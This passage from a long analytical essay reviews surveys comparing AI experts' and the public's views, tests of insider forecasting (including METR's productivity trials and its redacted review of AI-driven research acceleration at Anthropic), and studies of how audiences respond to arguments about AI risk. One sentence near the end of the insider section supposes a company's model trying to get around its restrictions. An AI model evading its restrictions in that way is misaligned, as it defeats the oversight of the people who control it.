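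Sceptics could also use the survey to argue that fear of AI comes from not knowing how it works, because the most concerned experts knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts. A correlation doesn't establish either explanation. Participants' opinions hardly changed when Field had them read a short passage about AI, though a few minutes' reading is a poor test of what years of study might do.

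### Who sits on an expert panel

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a panel of specialists, rather than a few celebrities or the recipients of a mass email. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, who took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. The percentages below cover only the members who gave personal details.

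| | People who answered | Make-up of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Region | 211 | North America 43%, Europe 36%, Asia 8%, Oceania 7%, Middle East 3%, Latin America and the Caribbean 1%, Africa 1% |
| Sex or gender | 269 | Male 68%, female 26%, other 5% |
| Employer | 227 | Universities 45%, other research organisations 24%, companies developing the most advanced AI 4%, other companies 13%, government 5%, other organisations 9% |

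Only nine panel members said they worked for a company developing the most advanced AI, so such insiders did not dominate the panel. Its geographic imbalance is a bigger problem. Two members gave their region as Africa and three as Latin America or the Caribbean, while 167 came from North America or Europe. The panel therefore had few people who could judge whether AI will affect Nigeria, for example, differently from Canada.

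Nearly all the members had worked on AI risk for at least two years. The researchers invited some, colleagues recommended others, and others nominated themselves on a public form. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts.

Their main result needs careful reading for that reason and because they defined catastrophe broadly. On average, the panel gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, financial losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A very expensive series of cyberattacks would count even if nearly everyone survived. These figures therefore can't be compared with Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction. Whether experts are good at such predictions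 is a separate question.

The panel's members, who study the dangers of AI professionally, also disagreed about which risks were most worrying. When each member chose the three that concerned them most, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, while 24% included the concentration of power and 22% included large-scale disinformation and surveillance.

Panel members thought AI users and the wider public were the most exposed to almost every risk, but gave the wider public only 2 or 3 out of 5 for responsibility. One expert wrote that people in this position "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". The study defined responsibility as a mixture of duty, ability and having caused the harm, so a low score means the panel thought the public shouldn't have to fix the problem, not that it wanted to deny the public a say.

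### Researchers and the public compared

Researchers are much more optimistic about AI than the public, but nobody knows by how much. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers' answers with those the Office for National Statistics collected from British adults in 2023. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) put their own questions to 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025.

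| Survey | View | Researchers or practitioners | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |
| Loakman and Lin | AI's present impact on society is negative | 46% | 83% |
| Loakman and Lin | AI brings no net benefit in any of the areas listed | 21% | 56% |

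The public is more negative in every row, but the levels differ widely. It is unlikely that the share of AI professionals with a negative view really rose from 9% to 46% in a year. The questions are worded differently, and a person can think that AI is doing harm now and still expect its benefits to outweigh the harm eventually. Recruitment probably matters too. Loakman and Lin found participants through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people fill in one another's surveys, and people with strong feelings about AI are more likely to answer that kind of invitation. We can't use their sample to estimate what share of practitioners or of the public takes a negative view, although it supports the finding that the two groups differ.

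Loakman and Lin suggest self-interest as one possible explanation for why 31% of practitioners, but only 4% of the public, thought companies should be able to train AI on copyrighted material without explicit consent. They reason that practitioners' jobs are often lucrative and that faster development could help their careers. That is plausible, but the survey did not ask people for their reasons, and the London survey gives some reason to doubt it. In that survey, 47% of university researchers and 43% of those in industry wanted companies to get explicit permission before training on someone's work. If money were the main explanation, the gap between the two groups would probably be larger.

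They also suggest that practitioners who think AI is harmful may stay in the field to steer it in a better direction. Some may, but others may stay because they need the income, and the survey doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

Researchers' views are closer to the public's on harms than on benefits. In the London comparison, both groups chose the same three main dangers from a list: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. For the fourth, the British public chose worse customer service and researchers chose less social contact. In 2025, the Pew Research Center published a survey of 1,013 American AI experts alongside one of more than 5,000 American adults. Loakman and Lin report that the experts were much more hopeful than the public about AI's effects on medicine, education and the economy. O'Donovan and colleagues report that both groups wanted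 more regulation.

People who agree about dangers can still want different things from a system. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked 175 practitioners and a representative sample of 743 Americans to judge values such as privacy and fairness. Some questions described a particular case, such as a bank using AI to reject loan applications. On average, practitioners considered the values less important than the public did. They also chose fairness as a priority more often, while the public emphasized safety, privacy and how well the system worked more than practitioners did. The survey predates ChatGPT, so both groups' views may have changed, but it suggests that well-meaning engineers may not choose what their users would.

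### Time magazine's hundred

In 2023, Time magazine listed the 100 most influential people in AI. Of them, 43 were chief executives or founders and 11 were billionaires, so the people who speak for AI in public are not a sample of researchers. For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) read Time's interviews with the people on the list and noted every hope and fear. They then recruited a group of 330 Americans that matched the national population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics.

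Each participant described their own hopes and fears, looked at what some of the famous people had said, and then voted on ten random pairs drawn from 20 of the famous people's hopes and 20 of their fears. In each vote, participants chose which one they would wish, ten years from now, that society had spent its money on. Making sure AI upholds human rights ranked first out of 40, avoiding AI that operates without human oversight ranked third, and preventing AI from destroying humanity ranked sixth.

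To compare the two groups, Moreira and colleagues looked up how far down the public's list each item was that a famous person had mentioned, and averaged the positions:

misalignment = sum of (mentions × position) ÷ total mentions

The position runs from 0 at the top of the list to 1 at the bottom. If a group of executives mentioned human rights three times and democratic AI development, which the public ranked 33rd, once, they would score about 0.2. They would score 0.5 by mentioning items at random. Influential people under 38 came closest to the public, followed by academics and people who were not billionaires. Older people were the furthest away.

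The views of women on Time's list were a poor match for those of women in the public sample, and the same was true of people of colour. Adding a few prominent women to a panel may be right for other reasons, but it won't necessarily add the views of most women on AI.

The paper's least secure claim is that the public fears AI getting out of control, while influential people emphasise regulation, "seemingly to deflect attention" from their focus on making money. The part about motives is a guess that magazine interviews can't confirm. Only 31% of the people on the list came from industry, so many of them had no AI product to sell.

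The contrast itself is also doubtful. When people described their fears and hopes in their own words, job loss was the most common theme among both the public and prominent figures. The public also ranked clear objectives and strict guardrails for AI fourth out of 40, and ranked the fear that strict regulation would slow AI down last. The public therefore seems to agree with influential people who call for regulation.

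Some of the differences, such as the more specific examples famous people gave, may come from the method. Time's reporters asked famous people about their work, so a founder whose company makes driverless cars would naturally talk about driverless cars. The public answered direct questions about hope and fear.

### What researchers want from the public

Social scientists use the term "deficit model" for the view that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it, and that explaining it will remove the distrust. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the London survey, found that AI researchers tend to think this way. Their answers about their greatest worry fit that finding. About 200 (5.4%) said that the public misunderstands AI, while only about four (0.1%) mentioned the public's lack of involvement in governing it.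 One researcher wished that people knew roughly how AI works, as they do with a washing machine.

Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about the risks. But researchers in universities, companies and government were about equally likely to agree that most people don't understand the potential risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

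The deficit model, which predicts that people who know more will be less worried, is at best half right. Participants in the study of Time's list who knew more about AI were more hopeful than those who knew little, but people in jobs that need long training were less hopeful than people in jobs that need little. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 30% of the public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and their views did not differ significantly from everyone else's. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research mainly from North America and Europe and found that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic, but can also be more concerned about certain risks and uses.

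Field's survey of experts is also hard to reconcile with the model in which explanation reassures people, because those who knew most about safety research were more worried. Explaining AI to people might make them more hopeful about medicine and more anxious about control, so a company that expected only to reassure them could be disappointed.

The London researchers also wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation. This means involving people in decisions about what to do with a system after it leaves the laboratory, rather than what to research and build. There is a reasonable case for waiting, because it is hard to give a useful opinion on a mathematical idea that may never become a product. Patients can say more about a diagnostic tool once they know what it will diagnose. But if the public is involved only then, it can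 influence how a hospital uses the tool but not the decision to develop it instead of something else.

Researchers share some of this frustration. Most of those in the London survey said that the technology industry has too much influence over priorities for AI research. Two-thirds also thought that whoever builds an AI system should have to answer for its effects. Researchers might have some sympathy for members of the public, who have even less influence over what gets built.

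### Whether people feel excluded

None of the survey questions described so far asked members of the public whether they feel shut out of the debate about AI. Some came close. For example, most American adults in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's 2020 survey wanted the public to have a say, but they could have believed it already had one.

Distrust is another possible sign that people want to take part in decisions about AI. Dreksler and colleagues found that people generally want AI to be carefully managed and regulated, but have only low to middling trust in technology companies to manage it, and often not much more in governments. But people who distrust airlines rarely ask to help inspect aircraft, and people who distrust an AI company might likewise just want a competent regulator to watch it.

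Questions about consent are closer to the complaint, because they concern whether companies should ask people before using something of theirs. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 90% of the public opposed training AI on copyrighted material without explicit consent. In a British poll that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, only 37% said that companies should need explicit permission from the creator, and 25% didn't know. The two polls used different questions and recruited participants differently, so a campaigner and a company could each accurately cite the result that supports their position.

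The votes on Time's list are the best evidence of how much people care about participation relative to other goals. "Promote inclusive and democratic AI development" came 33rd out of 40, and including more young people on advisory boards came 36th. But preventing a few people from gaining power through AI came ninth, and building AI that meets the needs of local communities came tenth. People seem to care more about who holds power and who benefits than about committees and consultations.

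Small differences in that ranking mean little. With 330 people each voting on ten pairs, an average item appeared in at most 165 comparisons, so chance could easily move it several places. Participants were also choosing how to spend money, so someone who wanted a say in AI might still have preferred to spend the money on a scientific breakthrough, especially if they thought having a say should be free.

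A more basic reason why polls reveal so little about exclusion may be that they mostly ask what people think about AI. Dreksler and colleagues distinguish this from how people feel about AI and what they do. Drawing on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023, they found that the vast majority of questions in public opinion surveys were about what people think. Exclusion is partly a feeling, and it also shows in behaviour, for example when someone stops going to meetings where nobody explains the terms. Asking whether AI will do more good than harm would not measure that feeling or behaviour.

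Dreksler and colleagues value polls partly because they let people affected by AI be heard, but acknowledge that surveys are a limited form of participation. One limit is that the pollster chooses the questions. A nurse who has seen an AI system miss a patient's symptoms can tell a pollster that she is "somewhat concerned" about AI in health care, but the pollster won't learn what she saw unless the survey gives her space to describe it.

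## Whether working inside AI makes people better judges of it

Surveys show what people who work in AI believe, but not whether they are right. An insider who expects enormous changes may have seen something that outsiders haven't, or may just have spent years among people who expect the same thing. A few tests since 2022 help to distinguish between these explanations. AI experts came closer than skilled generalists to predicting how fast AI would improve. But experts, including staff of leading AI companies, were badly wrong about how much AI tools would speed up a group of experienced programmers.

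### The claim to have seen it first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that "perhaps a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was about to happen, and that he was one of them (Aschenbrenner, 2024). Analysts still thought the boom might be near its peak, and commentators said that language models only predict the next word. Aschenbrenner expected national security agencies to step in soon, followed by an all-out race with China or, with bad luck, a war.

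Shumer runs OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing assistant. His essay *Something big is happening in AI* (2026) addresses people who don't work in AI. It compares the moment to February 2020, when a few people were worrying about a virus and most others thought they were overreacting. The essay had 65 million views within two days, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*.

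The best argument for listening to insiders is that they use systems the public can't. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones and run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. Insiders who already use the models the public will get next year don't need unusual judgement to know what those models can do.

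Shumer offered weaker evidence than that. *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, by Pavón, objects that his evidence is almost entirely his own experience of telling an AI what to build, walking away and coming back to finished work. Pavón also rejects Shumer's comparison with the pandemic, because a virus spreads whatever institutions do, while a technology has to get past regulators, purchasing departments and liability rules. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in a reply that reused Shumer's title, accept that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed but call the rest of the essay irresponsible. These critics mostly accepted Shumer's account of what AI had done for him but disputed his conclusions about everybody else's future, which running an AI company had not taught him much about.

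### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that being close to a technology can make people less sure of it. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, he described engineers who doubted the missiles' accuracy because they knew how shaky some of the measurements were. Officials who relied on the accuracy figures but did not produce them were much more confident. People who opposed the missiles or preferred bombers doubted the figures most. Plotted against distance from the laboratory, uncertainty starts fairly high, dips and then climbs again, and MacKenzie called the dip the certainty trough.

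Shumer plausibly belongs in the trough, since his company builds a product with AI but does not develop the most advanced models. Executives and investors may belong there too. We cannot infer from the theory who is right, because the engineers might be too doubtful and the officials correct by luck. But it is a reason for outsiders not to treat "insiders" as one group, and to ask whether a confident insider has worked with the evidence or only heard about it.

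Money may also affect what insiders say. *Response to Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening'* (2026), by a former investment banker who is learning to write software, argues that people in the industry exaggerate because hype pays. Shumer sells an AI product, and Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund that bets on AI. But a financial interest can also encourage accuracy, because an investor who misjudges AI loses money. A company selling software, by contrast, can profit from an exaggeration long before anyone checks it. We therefore learn more from how someone's predictions turned out than from their financial interests.

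### Forecasts that have come due

Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics or "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts, explained them and tried to change one another's minds. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. The debate hardly brought the two groups closer.

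Nobody can check those two figures yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those forecasts with the results. The first four rows of the table give the probability each group assigned to what AI achieved, and the last two give each group's median forecast for a green technology.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Result |
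|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
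| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32m tonnes | 0.60m tonnes | 0.01m tonnes |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave the four actual results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same general advance in language models lay behind all four results. If they count as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7) would give about 65 to 1, but this is valid only if the results were independent.

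The forecasts for green technologies are another reason for caution, because the experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters but were less accurate. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot of the technology they study, and AI happened to be a field where high expectations were correct. The experts were also specialists of many kinds, not just employees of AI companies, so the tournament tested expert knowledge more than inside experience.

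Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants the public to estimate probabilities unaided. But individual experts and superforecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed existing trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, as one would expect mathematically.

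The more accurate forecasters did not agree about extinction, so a novice can't simply follow them. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are some reason to trust them about how capable AI will become, but they don't show that 3% is a better estimate of the risk of extinction than 0.38%.

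Later studies have not settled the matter. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025), a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined what would happen if AI progress became three times as fast. METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute and other experts to define the questions, but still saw signs that participants had understood them differently. In November 2025 the institute introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects experts' predictions over time and so should allow more frequent scoring. The specialists in that autumn's Delphi survey of AI risks were predicting catastrophes within five years, so their forecasts cannot be fully checked until 2030.

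### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Shumer's kind of evidence, what a person notices while using AI at work, is easier to test than a forecast. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks on software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers listed the tasks first and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then assigned each task at random to one of two conditions: AI allowed or AI forbidden. They measured the effect as:

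change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The tasks took the programmers 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The researchers also asked specialists to predict the result. Economists expected a time saving of 39% and machine-learning experts expected 38%. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at the companies developing the most advanced AI, so in this trial, knowing how the tools worked gave them no advantage over the economists. The programmers, who knew the projects, were wrong by less than either group. That resembles MacKenzie's trough, although his trough describes certainty and the trial measured optimism.

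Sixteen programmers are a small sample, and these worked to demanding standards on large, mature projects they knew unusually well, which left AI less room to help. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They did not claim that AI slows down programmers in general. Still, the trial shows that skilled people can use a tool for months and be wrong about whether it saves them time.

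Programmers may now be right that AI speeds up their work. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Ten programmers from the first trial and 47 new ones did more than 800 tasks. The original ten were 18% faster with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new ones were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

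However, the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing from the data. Many programmers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI, and METR had made refusing easier by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One participant compared going back to working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished no tasks in the AI-forbidden condition.

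By late 2025, the ten original programmers may have been saving about as much time as they had wrongly believed they were saving that spring. An insider could be wrong about the present in this way and still be, almost by accident, a good guide to the following year.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of the work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it easy to produce things nobody much needs, such as an elaborate display of a researcher's data. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold rise in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the published work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

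METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. METR offers several possible reasons, including that its staff do different work, but leans weakly towards the explanation that they remembered the first trial and lowered their estimates accordingly. If so, they judged AI better because they knew how people misjudge it, which outsiders can learn too.

AI companies also survey their own staff about these gains. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic cited such a survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and the way the questions were framed, and pointed out that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

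### Evidence that stays inside the company

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR better evidence by letting it see internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined test scores, computing power and staff numbers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

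METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

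Readers cannot see why METR reached many of its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other AI developers. The removed material includes METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

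Outsiders can still check some of the claim, because anyone with enough money can run public tests on released models. But Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at those models could argue that there had been a single jump, with the release of Anthropic's Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models made this explanation hard to maintain, and outsiders have to take those scores on trust.

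Outsiders can also work out what the published figures imply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, did this without having seen the unredacted report, although she works at METR. AI improves because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose computing power has been contributing between a third and a half of the growth, and that its contribution stays the same. For total growth to double, better methods must then supply all of the increase:

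required speed-up in methods = 2 + (computing power's share ÷ methods' share)

That gives 2.5 if computing power contributed a third and 3 if it contributed half, which matches Cotra's estimate. She widens the range to 2–3 because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the supply of computing power grows no faster than before, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling that rate would therefore require researchers to work four or nine times as fast. Cotra raises the requirement to about 10 times because the easiest discoveries come first, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

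The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model could be made to match many different self-reports by changing its exponent. If labour mattered more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, making discoveries 2.5 times as fast would require a speed-up of only 3.7. With an exponent of 0.3, it would require a speed-up of 21. METR's first trial also showed that self-reports can be very unreliable, and Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain.

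That leaves METR's reputation and the terms on which it worked. METR could at least say when Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic had more power over an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which discloses that the company could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

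METR also had no obvious wish to find a large acceleration. Its best-known result was that AI had slowed programmers down, and Mowshowitz says its team had not expected AI research to speed up much. Findings that surprise the people who report them deserve some extra trust. But Mowshowitz also takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published evidence. The people closest to the evidence were again less certain than some of their readers. METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together.

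Without access to private documents, the public can also get a misleading impression of what a company thinks. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Separately, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary,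 but readers could not learn from it how close to 2 the company's estimate was.

Members of Parliament have tried to get the missing evidence. On 4 December 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the House of Commons business committee the full report. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, accepted the same day that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, and asked to see it in confidence by 11 December.

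Byrne's proposal would let elected representatives check the evidence, though not ordinary people themselves. Anthropic's reason for secrecy has some merit, because publishing research methods that speed up AI could make the race faster. It is a weaker reason for stopping a few MPs from reading the report in confidence, particularly as METR's staff have already seen the material. The report could still leak, and the committee would need technical help to understand it.

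### What inside experience is good for

Insiders have been most useful in reporting what AI can already do. Mowshowitz argues that people at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that AI was accelerating their research, and that outsiders were surprised only because they had not believed them. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5, and six weeks later METR put the figure at about 2. Anthropic's estimate was closer to METR's, although METR used the company's own data.

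People who work in AI have less of an advantage in judging questions that are further from the technology. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found the dated predictions in *Situational Awareness* more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner correctly predicted, for example, that models would use more processing power while working out their answers. But he also expected governments to treat AI as a matter of national security, and they instead allowed commercial deals and loosened export controls. A few years at OpenAI could have taught him a lot about where computing was going, but not much about how a president would weigh a trade deal against a security risk.

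The same distinction helps in judging a warning from a departing employee. If she says that her company's newest model tried to get around its restrictions, she may be one of very few people who know, and somebody should ask to see the records. If she says that AI is doing most of her work, a measurement would be better evidence than her impression. Her job gives her no special authority if, like Jacob Coxon, she warns that humanity may have only five years left.

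## What audiences take from expert arguments about AI risk

Most people can't check an expert's warning about AI, so they judge it by the argument and by what they know about the expert. Since 2023, researchers have surveyed an audience before and after a talk and shown thousands of people different messages about AI. People often changed their minds, and in the few tests that varied the source of a message, the content mattered much more than the source. It is less clear that people accept good arguments more readily than bad ones.

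### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, debated Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The event sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023).

The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained support won. At the start, 67% backed the motion. Munk Debates' results page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), lists a swing of 3 points to LeCun and Mitchell. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives 4, and other accounts report as many as 6. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. It is unclear how many people replied or whether they resembled those who had voted in the hall.

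A few days later, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. The swing doesn't show that, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a share *p* of the audience supports the motion and the same fraction *x* of each side switches. Then:

fall in support = x × (2p − 1)

If both sides are equally persuasive, a fall of 3 points from 67% in favour requires about 9% of each side to switch. In an audience of 1,000, about 59 people would abandon the motion and 29 would adopt it, so 88 would have changed their minds. The majority side loses ground because it has more supporters to lose. Since 92% of the audience had said they were willing to change their minds, a good deal of switching in both directions is plausible.

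The vote is therefore very weak evidence that LeCun and Mitchell had the better arguments. It is also weak evidence about the public, because people who buy tickets to a debate about extinction probably care more about the subject than most people do.

The vote was harder to interpret because the speakers understood the motion differently. Before the debate, LeCun told The Hub, a Canadian news site, that if developers couldn't make superhuman AI safe, "we're just not going to build it". He pointed out that engineers in the 1950s had considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets and dropped them as too dangerous. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise the threat so that somebody would avert it. A listener could accept LeCun's whole argument and still vote either way, depending on whether they counted a danger that people will avert as a threat.

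Tegmark responded to LeCun's confidence by talking more about how companies behave than about the technology. He told The Hub that thinkers had long advised developers not to connect powerful systems to the internet or teach them to write code, and that companies had done both under commercial pressure. Non-experts can weigh that argument against the nuclear cars example without any mathematics. They could also notice that LeCun said he wasn't worried because he had a potential solution to the safety problem, while also saying that nobody had built it or knew whether it worked.

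Mitchell argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms and that human-level AI was too far off to worry about, though the motion set no date. The commentators in *Munk Debate on AI commentary* strongly agreed with her that the feared scenarios were speculation, and thought none of the four debaters had made a credible case from evidence. Some viewers who already feared AI thought her side had much weaker arguments and were surprised by the vote. Both groups had followed the debate closely, but they disagreed about who had argued well.

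### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk that March. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, summarised the book's argument for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected from colleagues, including that systems trained on human writing might understand human values better. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

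About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table leaves out the one person who had previously heard nothing about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
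|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

Kestin and Soares report that 60% of those with little familiarity became more concerned. That is nine of 15 people, a group so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 84%. Only two of the ten experts became less concerned. None of the ten raised their estimates, but there would be about an 8% chance of this even if experts were as likely to do so as the people who knew "a great deal".

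The overall pattern, that people who knew less changed their views more, is better supported. Newcomers may have been learning, since someone who has read the arguments for years has little left to discover in an hour. They may also have been easier to sway because they couldn't spot gaps in the arguments. Their confidence in their own estimates rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. That is a large gain after an hour on a question that the forecasters in the 2022 tournament argued about for months without getting much closer to agreement.

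The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice or from politeness towards the speaker. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. He and Kestin acknowledge that respondents may have felt social pressure, though the survey was anonymous. They asked people only after the event how familiar they had been with the subject, and someone who had just heard a surprising argument might have remembered knowing less than they did.

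Having a similar audience listen to LeCun for an hour would be a more revealing comparison. If the newcomers moved as far towards reassurance as these newcomers did towards alarm, they would probably be following whichever speaker they heard.

The audience was also unusual. Harvard had advertised the event mainly to its arts and sciences faculty and to a bookshop's mailing list, and the book's title would have put off many people who found its claim absurd. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

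### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Experiments that randomly assign people to messages avoid many of these problems. Hoes and Gilardi (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025) tested the claim Mitchell had made in Toronto. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

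The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because testing many hypotheses makes some false positives likely.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
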